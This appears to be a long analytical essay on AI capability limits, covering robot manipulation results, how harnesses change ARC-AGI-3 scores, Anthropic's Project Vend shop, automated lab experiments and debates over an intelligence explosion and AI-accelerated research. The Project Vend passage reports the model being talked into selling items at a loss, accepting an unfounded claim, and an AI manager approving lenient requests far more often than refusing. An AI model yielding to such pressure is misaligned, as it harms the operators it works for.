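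In tests reported in 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), Astra put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2. 母 (2026), in *当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子*, quotes the robotics founder Xu Huazhe, whose company found that Astra could pick up a chopstick, turn it and hand it over, but could not push things with chopsticks, stack boxes or fold clothes. Xu concluded that general models can now identify what is on a table and work out how to reach it, but cannot predict how objects respond to force.

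Some of the missing knowledge can still be put into words. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in which a language model recognised a pot but grasped it badly. After a hint to use the handles, the model lifted the pot steadily with both hands. In the same test, language models were better than a specialised robot model at following instructions and understanding space, but worse at tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

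Astra's results weaken the claim that a model needs training on robots to control one. They do not show that text alone is enough, because Astra also learned from images. They suggest that Moravec's paradox combines at least two problems, deciding where to move and controlling contact. General training is starting to solve the first. The second is harder, partly because a photograph of a hand on a sponge does not show how hard the hand is pressing.

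### What robots do reliably

Demonstrations are a poor guide to what a robot does every day. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) therefore looked for evidence of reliability, speed and transfer. In February 2026, robots were already delivering food in several cities, inspecting underwater equipment and picking varied items in warehouses. Roboticists put the reliability of the warehouse robots above 99 percent. Robots did most other manual tasks only in the laboratory.

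Rivière and Denain explain the difference by how much error the task allows and how much its surroundings change. A robot can safely be 10 centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when grasping a glass. A warehouse can be arranged around its robots, while a household buys new pans and moves the furniture. They considered transfer to new objects and places the main bottleneck. They considered speed a smaller one because a robot that folds laundry slowly while its owner is out still saves the owner time.

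Results since then have improved quickly. In *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), Playground compares robot models on five tests it has followed since January 2025. The share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in one year, then to 43 percent in the three months to November 2026. General language models now hold the top two places in Playground's wider index. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

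Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test that also allows some learning by doing. Each language model controlled a simulated humanoid through five practice attempts at a task and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then made ten attempts at the task in new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model that painted the bridge, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. It played every melody on a toy piano and got every sum right on an abacus, but neither it nor any other model put any laundry into the washing machine.

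The table compares some of Rivière and Denain's ratings with later results. Their scale runs from "early research stage" through "significant limits in lab", "validated in lab" and "pilot deployment" to "production deployment".

| Task | Rating in February 2026 | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | Validated in lab | Helix 2.5 dealt with all four towels in 62% of trials in unfamiliar homes |
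| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Helix 2.5 made the bed in 67% of trials in unfamiliar homes |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Language models got 5 dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 simulated attempts |
| Inserting small objects | Significant limits in lab | GPT-6 Astra fitted a puzzle piece in 2 of 20 attempts; GPT-6.2 Astra fitted a part onto a cart in 10 of 10 simulated attempts |

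The later tests were often easier or harder than the tasks Rivière and Denain defined, so the rows show progress only roughly. The clearest change is in transfer. By February, robots had tidied or folded laundry in unfamiliar homes, but there was little evidence of how often they would succeed. Figure has now published a success rate of 56 percent across 30 such homes, which is well below what most people would accept from a machine that handles their belongings.

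### A body of one's own

Most of the data that helped these robots came from other bodies. Index recorded people, and GEN-0's pre-training data came from different people and places than the data for its final tasks. Engineers can also copy the trained model to every robot of the same type. This is strong evidence against a version of the developmental claim in which each mind must acquire physical skill through its own body.

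A weaker version of the claim still holds, because someone had to do the work physically before it could be recorded, and most of these systems also needed some data that matched the robot and the task. The amount of matching data needed probably depends on how different the bodies are. Dream-1 needed none for robots that resembled those in its training data, and its predecessor needed half an hour of it for a new type of robot. No one yet knows how much a robot with an entirely new shape would need.

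Many roboticists doubt that pre-training on recordings will ever be enough. 极客公园 quotes Nikolai Ensslen, a developer of humanoid robots, who considers Figure's results proof that imitation does not generalise. He counts a robot as generalising only if it works every time in a new place. That definition is unusually strict, since a person who makes the bed properly in two unfamiliar homes out of three has clearly transferred some skill. Tony Zhao, whose company Sunday Robotics competes with Figure, made a more modest criticism: useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation, and Figure's robots failed 183 times.

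Errors can also compound when a robot learns by imitation. Demonstrators rarely make serious mistakes, so their recordings seldom show how to recover from one. A robot that drifts slightly off course enters a less familiar situation, where it makes a larger error and drifts further. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved that if an imitator errs with probability ε at each step in familiar situations, its total error over T steps can grow in proportion to εT², not just εT, so in the worst case a task ten times as long produces a hundred times as much error.

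The usual fix is to let the robot act, see where it goes wrong and train it on those situations too. Robots can learn some recovery from recordings. Helix 2.5, for example, stepped back and changed its stance when it was badly placed. But if Ensslen is right that recordings will not teach them enough, robots will have to learn partly from their own attempts, as Silver and Sutton recommend for AI in general.

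Xu's point about force also suggests that robots may need touch sensors and many hours of pressing, pulling and spilling, because cameras record contact only indirectly. Wang Qian, the founder of another robotics company, argues in 母's report that if OpenAI or Anthropic entered robotics, they would have to collect physical data and deal with hardware like everyone else. Astra's speed and size are also obstacles. Williams notes that it stops for seconds between movements to compute the next one, and the Princeton researcher Zeyu Shen told him that it reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too large to run on board a robot.

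These are good reasons to expect that robots will need practice, faster models and better sensors, but they don't imply that each robot must practise for itself. When one robot drops a plate, its developers can add the attempt to the training data for the model it shares with other robots. Each robot's own body would matter only where it differs from the others, such as in a worn gear or a slack cable, and a short calibration might correct for that.

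## How tools and access to information change what a model can do

A robot usually needs new hardware to gain a new sense, but a language model on a server may need only a few lines of software. This makes it easier to test the claim that engineers can give a machine senses and ways to act. Researchers can keep the model fixed, change what it can see, remember and do, and measure the difference.

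### What a harness does

A current model can work through many channels. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* mentions filling in online forms, updating customer records, analysing scientific data and testing software. The table also includes channels to the physical world.

| Channel | What the model receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Documents, program code, its own notes | Write and edit them |
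| Search and browsing | Web pages, scientific papers | Follow links, fill in forms |
| Code execution | Results and error messages | Calculate, test an idea, build a new tool |
| Screen | Pictures of a computer's display | Click, type and scroll |
| Business software | Customer records, prices, calendars | Update records, send messages |
| Sensors | Images, sounds, temperatures | Choose what to measure next |
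| Laboratory equipment | Measurements from experiments | Order further experiments |

In most of these cases, the model still only produces text. The harness first gives it the task and a description of each tool. When the model writes a request in the agreed format, such as a search for "Irish postcode format", the harness checks that its settings permit the request, runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then writes another request or a final answer.

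The harness also controls what a model can remember. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and its network normally doesn't change while it works, so it can use something that happened an hour ago only if the harness recorded it and shows it the record.

### One fault, with and without records

Suppose the owner of a German online furniture shop tells a model that some customers can't complete their orders and asks it to fix the fault. Suppose 32 possible causes would explain the complaint equally well. Without access to the company's systems, the model's best guess has a 1 in 32 chance of being right. Better reasoning can't improve those odds, because nothing in the complaint favours one cause over another. The model can only suggest checks or ask questions.

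Now suppose the harness lets the same model read the shop's records. The error log shows that every failed order since Tuesday came from Ireland, which leaves four of the 32 possible causes. The record of software changes shows that on Tuesday a programmer made the address form accept only digits in postcodes. That works for German postcodes, but Irish ones also contain letters. The model changes the form, runs a test order and reports that the fault is gone.

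Narrowing 32 possible causes to one takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information. The error log supplied three bits and the record of changes supplied two. The model still needed some ability, because it had to choose where to look and recognize an Irish postcode. But a much weaker model with these records would do better than a much stronger one without them.

### Two scores for one model

The clearest measurements come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, designed the games to test how efficiently a system learns something new. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal. A score of 100 percent means completing every level in no more actions than a typical human who solved it.

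Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model scored 70.3 percent in the standard setup and 100 percent in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The adapted setup did not give the model the rules of the games. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard setup carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep. The adapted setup, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between actions and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

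OpenAI had found the same problem in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used "compaction" to summarise older material instead of dropping it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text.

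*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports a fuller comparison for the model that came between those two. The testers ran the model in both harnesses, on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish, and varied how much it reasoned.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
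| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the Standard harness, the model generally scored much higher with more reasoning, although it did better with no reasoning than with low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning puts more of its thinking into the notes, which the harness keeps. In the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference, and the model scored higher with no private reasoning than it did in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Much of the extra effort in the Standard harness probably went into repeating reasoning the model had already done.

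A bottleneck supports Chollet's pessimism only if it is hard to remove. GPT-6 Astra's memory was a bottleneck of the kind he described, but changing the settings removed it and made the tests cheaper to run.

### Looking things up

Other tools bring in information from outside the model. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 difficult questions written by experts in many subjects. In November 2025, Google reported that its model Gemini 3 Pro answered 37.5 percent of them correctly without tools and 45.8 percent with web search and the ability to run code.

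The gain of about eight points is much smaller than the gains in the puzzle games. This makes sense because the questions were chosen to be hard to answer with a quick search, and a model that can't interpret a question in advanced algebra can't identify which page would help. Some of the gain may also be spurious, since many of the exam's questions are public and a model with a browser could come across the answers.

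### A shop with better records

In 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let the company's model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Willison in *Project Vend*, Claude's initial tools included notes, web search and a way to message customers on Slack. The shop lost money, and staff persuaded Claude to sell items, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

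Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the model had software for tracking customers, suppliers and orders. Its inventory system now always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also compare suppliers in a browser and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also told it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, and considered this one of the most effective changes. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared during this phase.

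Anthropic also replaced the model with newer versions, and customers had grown tired of pressing for discounts, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the tools. But the shop's mistakes suggest how tools could help. A shopkeeper who can't see what an item cost will easily sell it too cheaply, and showing the cost is an obvious remedy.

More information did not prevent other mistakes. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, the model and a second AI agent acting as its manager were ready to agree. A 1958 law bans such contracts in the United States. The model could have found the law online, but had no reason to suspect it existed. Another time, an employee said that a whole part of the company had voted for a certain name for the AI manager, and the model believed this without evidence.

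Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them act more like friends than traders. Adding the AI manager didn't help much either. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, and Anthropic notes that it shared the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same model.

### Ordering experiments

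A model connected to a laboratory can discover things that nobody knew, whereas a search engine can only find what somebody has already recorded. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins in a mixture of molecules taken from cells instead of in living cells.

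GPT-5 proposed batches of mixtures with different ingredients and concentrations. Software rejected any that the equipment couldn't make. Robots mixed the rest and measured how much protein each produced, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next batch. In six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures. With the best one, the ingredients for a gram of a standard test protein cost $422, about 40 percent less than the previous record of $698. After GPT-5 received a computer, a web browser and relevant papers, it took three rounds to beat the record.

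GPT-5 learned by acting, as the gardener did with the coin toss, though it had no body of its own. People still prepared the ingredients and loaded the machines. The result covers only one protein, and it doesn't show how much GPT-5's choices mattered, because a simpler search program might also have found cheap mixtures if it had been allowed 36,000 attempts. But the robots' measurements were essential, because GPT-5 couldn't have known which mixture was best without test results, however well it reasoned.

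### What access leaves out

In the furniture shop, the model's repair could still be a mistake. Suppose the shop's carrier had lost several parcels on the way to Ireland, and the warehouse manager had phoned the programmer and asked them to stop Irish orders. The programmer chose the quickest way to block them and described the change as "tidy up address form". A model that had read every file in the company would treat the change as an error and reopen sales that the warehouse can't deliver.

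In his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", the economist Friedrich Hayek called this kind of knowledge knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples was a shipper who earns a living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half empty. Such facts are scattered among many people and soon go out of date, so Hayek thought no central planner could collect them all. Prices convey some of them. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why.

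Hayek's argument against central planning applies less strongly to a model that can run in thousands of warehouses at once and ask each manager what has changed. Asking takes little effort, and it would have prevented the mistake about Irish orders. But the model has to realise that there is something to ask about, and people don't always answer fully. The shipper, for example, has good reason not to tell a potential competitor about the half-empty ships.

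Some knowledge is missing from the records because the people who have it can't put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of recognising one face among a million without being able to say how. This tacit knowledge, as he called it, matters even in science, where researchers try to write everything down. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found nobody who had succeeded using written sources alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

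A harness can't retrieve tacit knowledge from files that don't contain it, but it can sometimes give a model another way to acquire that knowledge, as labelled photographs did for face recognition. An automated laboratory also avoids part of Collins's problem, because its robots can repeat a procedure only if someone has specified every movement. But someone with the skill must first turn that skill into a procedure the machines can carry out.

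With private data, the obstacle is permission. Hospital records, the terms of a rival's contracts and other people's messages are already written down, and connecting a model to them would often be easy. A more capable model would still lack access unless it persuaded the owner or broke in.

### Whether the ranking survives

A higher score with a better harness may reveal an ability that the model already had but couldn't show with the poorer harness. Or the score may measure what the model and harness can do together, just as a cyclist's speed depends on both the rider and the bicycle.

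The right description depends partly on what the harness provides. The Provider Adapter returned the model's own earlier reasoning, so the comparison to dim light fits better, although Clark and Chalmers might count that record as part of the model's mind. A harness that supplies facts or a method of working adds something the model didn't produce.

Comparing several models is a sharper test. If each model has a single fixed ability and the harness only affects how much of it shows, changing the harness should raise or lower the scores without changing the models' ranking. If the ranking changes, any claim that one model is more capable than another needs to specify the harness.

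The table shows the scores of three leading models on ARC-AGI-3. The Standard score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 comes from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The last column comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't label the harness, but the two OpenAI models' scores there match their Provider Adapter scores.

| Model | Standard harness | Score in ARC Prize's list of results |
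|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |

Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first in the Standard harness, almost nine points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, but last in the other column. The differences in that column are small because no model can score above 100 percent, but Fable's lead has clearly gone. OpenAI's account suggests this is because it trains its models to work with their past reasoning available, so a harness that removes that reasoning puts them in conditions they were not trained for.

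Fixed abilities could still plausibly explain the reversal if these models have several and the Standard harness puts more weight on keeping good notes. But accepting that explanation means giving up the idea of a single ranking, much as we would expect from the definitional claim.

Larger differences between models are more robust to changes in the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in the official harness, while GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7. When each could keep its reasoning, the scores were 38.3 and 99.9 percent, although the 38.3 comes from the public games. The title of The Next Web's article, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is therefore only half right. If the harness alone had produced the 99.9 percent, the older model should have come close to it with much the same help.

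A different kind of harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 13.3 to 95.35 percent, with no change to its network. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against the moves so far and use it to plan. The score is slightly inflated because the researchers reran games that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker model, scored higher with this harness than GPT-6 Astra did with the Standard harness, though on different games.

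Small models benefit as well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an open model that ran on one graphics card without internet access. It recorded confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files, and scored 75.56 percent on a contest's public leaderboard. One of the contest entries also used further training, so the files can't fully explain the result, which Frieder attributes to many complementary choices.

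These results create a practical problem for testers because any harness favours some models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that ARC Prize answered OpenAI's complaint in July by saying that a standard setup without company-specific settings was the fairest basis for comparison. ARC Prize has since decided to publish scores from both the Standard harness, which compares models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter, which is closer to what a customer would get.

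More capable models also rely less on their designers for a good harness. In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for its notes that fitted a whole plan on one line. When ARC Prize ran it in another harness that let it execute code, it wrote its own tools for each game, though it still had to be given a computer to run them on. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one to predict the guards' patrols, and then wrote a fourth to check its predictions against what happened.

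## Whether the environment, rather than ability, limits achievement

Poor surroundings can hold back a capable system, as the Standard harness held back GPT-6 Astra. The achievement claim is that they usually do, and that they limit achievement more than lack of ability does. Chollet argued that people with very high IQs don't achieve in proportion to their IQs, that most human problem-solving happens in culture and tools, and that speeding up one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. He concluded that better brains would not speed up progress much.

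### People with very high IQs

Chollet wrote that if the brain were the main limit on solving problems, people with IQs far outside the normal range would solve problems that others thought unsolvable, and would take over the world. Boaz Barak, who accepted this part of the argument, mentioned William James Sidis, who entered Harvard at 11 and spent much of his adult life in clerical jobs. In the 1920s, the psychologist Lewis Terman selected about 1,500 Californian children with very high IQs for a study that lasted decades. Many had successful careers, but none won a Nobel Prize, while two boys who had scored too low for the study, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later did.

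Other evidence suggests that ability matters even among very able people. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, another American project, followed people who had scored in the top 1 percent on a mathematics test at about 13. Those in the top quarter of this group later earned more doctorates and patents than those in the bottom quarter. Achievement "in proportion" to IQ also has no clear meaning. An IQ score only shows how a person ranks among other people, so a score of 150 does not mean one and a half times as much intelligence as a score of 100.

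In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky gave a biological reason why people can't differ very much. Suppose a complex new mental ability needed ten genes, and half the population carried each one. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, and that person's children would inherit a reshuffled set. Natural selection could therefore hardly favour the combination until every gene was common. He inferred that nearly everyone has the same complex mental machinery, and that Einstein had an unusually good version of it. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster.

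This is a strong reply to anyone who treats the smartest human as an upper limit, a view AlphaGo Zero had already disproved for Go, but it doesn't show that a mind far outside the human range would accomplish far more. Yudkowsky asked how observing the mathematician John von Neumann could teach anyone that a brain 100 times larger and a million times faster would achieve little. His question puts the burden of proof on Chollet, which is fair because Chollet had called an intelligence explosion impossible, but people who expect one also need evidence.

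Crivello defended the importance of individuals with the example of Einstein, who worked out special relativity while employed at a Swiss patent office. Many professors had more time, more books and better colleagues, so favourable circumstances can't explain why Einstein succeeded and they did not. Circumstances may still explain why somebody succeeded in about 1905, since Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had already worked out much of the mathematics. Crivello's other example, Isaac Newton, invented calculus while avoiding the plague in the countryside, but Gottfried Leibniz invented it independently a few years later. Ability seems to have decided who made these discoveries, while existing knowledge decided roughly when someone could make them. But that knowledge came from earlier discoveries, so better minds would also have brought the date forward.

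### Culture and chimpanzees

Chollet compared a scientist's own thinking to the work of a single transistor on a chip. In his view, the rest happens in other people's heads, in notes and computers, and in mathematical notation that took centuries to develop. He pointed out that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. Yudkowsky's standard answer was that chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too, yet humans far surpassed them.

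Two couples tested part of this by raising chimpanzees like human children, and neither animal developed a human mind. In 1931, the American psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a young chimpanzee called Gua into their home and raised her for nine months alongside their baby son, Donald. Gua learned to use a spoon and obey spoken requests, at first faster than Donald did, but she never learned to say a word. Another couple later spent years trying to teach a chimpanzee called Viki to speak, and she learned about four words.

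The opposite comparison, between similar brains in different surroundings, supports Chollet. People 30,000 years ago probably had brains much like ours, but none of them could have built a rocket.

The two comparisons suggest that ability and culture multiply each other's effects. A chimpanzee gains almost nothing from a library, and the most gifted human could not have learned physics before anyone had discovered it. Chollet is therefore right that people owe most of their achievements to culture. But better brains could still change a lot, because they could get more out of the same library and add to it faster.

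Yudkowsky's comparison doesn't show how long this would take. The first humans didn't build rockets either, and the gap between people and chimpanzees took hundreds of thousands of years to reach its present size. Yudkowsky expected AI to be quicker because people exchange ideas slowly, through speech, and every newborn starts from nothing. His example was a 1999 chess game in which the world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online with help from four strong players. Crivello's example was a crowd of 1.2 million people who took 394 hours to finish a Pokémon video game together, when one child can finish it in about 25.

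These examples show that many brains don't simply add up to one better brain, but both crowds had a poor way of working together. Scientists divide problems among themselves and build on one another's results, which works much better than having everyone press buttons at once.

Chollet also argued that modern science has progressed at a steady rate even though the world has put more and more resources into it. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent history but blamed human bureaucracy. Another explanation is that people make the easy discoveries first, which leaves the harder ones. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. If discoveries do get harder, better minds would have to keep improving just to maintain a faster pace.

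### What a bottleneck allows

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Chollet accepted that systems can improve themselves but said that new bottlenecks usually prevent an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky replied that a limit can exist and still be far away. He gave the example of a supernova, which isn't infinitely hot but is hot enough that a fireproof suit won't help anyone close to it. He added that people often get around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy kept growing instead of running out of wheat centuries ago.

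This is correct as logic, but it doesn't show where the limit lies in any particular case. A simple formula helps. Suppose a project consists of thinking and of waiting, for example for an experiment to finish. If thinking takes a share s of the total time and becomes k times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one part of a project can make the whole project at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast, where s is the share of the original time spent on that part. For example, suppose a project takes 50 days of thinking and 50 days of waiting. If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, it takes only 72 minutes, but the project still takes just over 50 days. Even instant thought would only halve the total time.

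The table gives the gain for different shares of time spent thinking. The last column assumes that better judgement also cuts the waiting to a fifth, for instance because researchers choose one informative experiment instead of running five.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | 1,000 times faster, with a fifth of the waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
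| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 48 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 334 |

When half the time is spent waiting, better judgement raises the gain from twofold to about tenfold, while thinking even faster would add almost nothing. Chollet describes a factory whose output doesn't rise when its conveyor belt speeds up. This analogy applies more to faster thinking than to better judgement, because a manager with good judgement might redesign the factory.

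Chollet wrote that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky disagreed, and imagined researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster but who had to run their experiments on computers of ordinary speed. He guessed that progress might be 50 times faster. By the formula, a 50-fold gain would require thinking to take up about 98 percent of research time. He also guessed that computers 1,000 times faster would speed up progress by at most a factor of five. But if the true figure were close to five, computing would take up about 80 percent of research time, and 1,000-fold faster thinking would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.25.

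Both guesses could still be roughly right if researchers changed how they worked. Yudkowsky expected the sped-up researchers to run smaller experiments, which need less computing. The formula leaves this out because it assumes a project's steps stay the same.

### Proofs and cancers

Mathematicians do very little waiting because they need almost no outside data except other people's proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding" (October 2026), the company had the proof on 18 October and, a day later, a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

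OpenAI released an AI proof of another famous conjecture that month, the Unique Games Conjecture, as Scott Aaronson recounts in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026). The conjecture implies that, for many problems of finding the best arrangement or plan, it is extremely hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than standard methods do. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contained a completely new construction.

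Chollet wrote that if intelligence were the bottleneck, exceptionally intelligent people would "solve major outstanding problems", and that they don't. AI systems now solve such problems in mathematics. Human experts had worked on both conjectures for many years with good libraries and colleagues, so they were not held back by a poor environment. The AI systems had learned from those experts' papers, as Chollet's point about culture would suggest, but they still went further.

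In medicine, by contrast, it can take months or years to find out whether a judgment was right. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026), in "Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...", reported a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Screening with AI support found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent when two radiologists worked without it. To calculate these figures, the researchers had to wait for the missed cancers to appear, which can happen at any time before a woman's next mammogram, usually 18 months to two years later.

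A faster AI would hardly have shortened the trial. If reading scans and analysing results took a tenth of the time, making that part 1,000 times faster would make the whole trial only about 1.1 times faster. Better judgement could help more than speed. Researchers can test an AI in an afternoon on old scans from women whose later cancers are on record, but old scans don't show how radiologists will respond to the AI's advice in a clinic. The trial also found 12 percent fewer cancers between screenings in the group with AI support, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Only a larger or longer trial can show whether the difference is real.

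### AI research at Anthropic

AI research lies between mathematics and medicine in how much the environment limits progress. Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes time and many chips, but they don't have to wait for a disease to develop. From August to October 2026, a small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

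METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models does not explain the acceleration.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Well-defined tasks may also be a poor guide to more complicated work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion. But if AI has caused even a modest acceleration, the speed of human thinking was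 a significant bottleneck in AI research, and Chollet was wrong about that.

Researchers' work must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and researchers find better methods. If each had contributed half of the earlier progress and only the methods improved faster, they would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, and the supply of computing for experiments doesn't grow faster than before, tripling the pace requires 3² = 9 times as much effective labour. Discoveries also become harder to make, and Cotra settles on a speed-up of roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold.

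By this Cotra means that every researcher would have to do everything ten times faster, including reading and talking, which is different from giving each of them nine assistants. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring any number of people. That April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had described even a fourfold speed-up of this kind as very unlikely.

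Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates that if the code is as good and as concise as before, researchers must be getting more than twice as much done. A commenter on Kwa's post argues that if researchers spent half their time on work other than coding, and each project needed the two in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. Because the amount rose eightfold, either people have moved towards projects that use more code, or much of the extra code is worth less. The comments include an example of the second possibility, in which a team tests many more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

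How far better thinking can replace experiments therefore matters a great deal. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

The table compares this formula with Amdahl's law when thinking takes 55 percent of the time. In both cases, research compute (the computing power for experiments) stays the same.

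| Speed-up of researchers | Gain with fixed steps | Gain with Greenblatt's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 12.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 44.7 |

The last figure is close to Yudkowsky's guess of 50. In Greenblatt's formula, researchers can always make up for a shortage of computing by thinking harder, and there is no upper limit. That seems too optimistic for very large speed-ups, because researchers can learn some facts about large models only by training one. Assuming fixed steps seems too pessimistic, because researchers do choose smaller or better experiments when computing is scarce.

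Tadepalli mainly argues that METR ruled out training compute, but not research compute, as the explanation for the acceleration. If AI makes researchers K times more productive, Anthropic has good reason to give them K times as much compute for experiments. Progress then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On this account, 55 percent of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI comes from AI's work and 45 percent from the extra compute, so AI's share of the total acceleration falls from 80 percent to 44 percent.

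The calculation assumes that the price of computing doesn't rise as Anthropic buys more of it. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, notes that Tadepalli thinks this assumption is probably false. If the price rises, Anthropic would add less computing and AI would deserve more of the credit. The summary also quotes an Anthropic researcher who is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", no longer on code.

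Dividing the credit between AI and the extra computing is somewhat arbitrary because, according to Tadepalli, Anthropic bought the computing after AI had given it more ideas to test. The researcher's remark fits Chollet's prediction that the bottleneck would move. But progress still sped up, and a company can ease the new bottleneck by buying chips.

According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check this finding. The need for human work is still a bottleneck, since METR believes AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About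 Twice as Fast* (2026).

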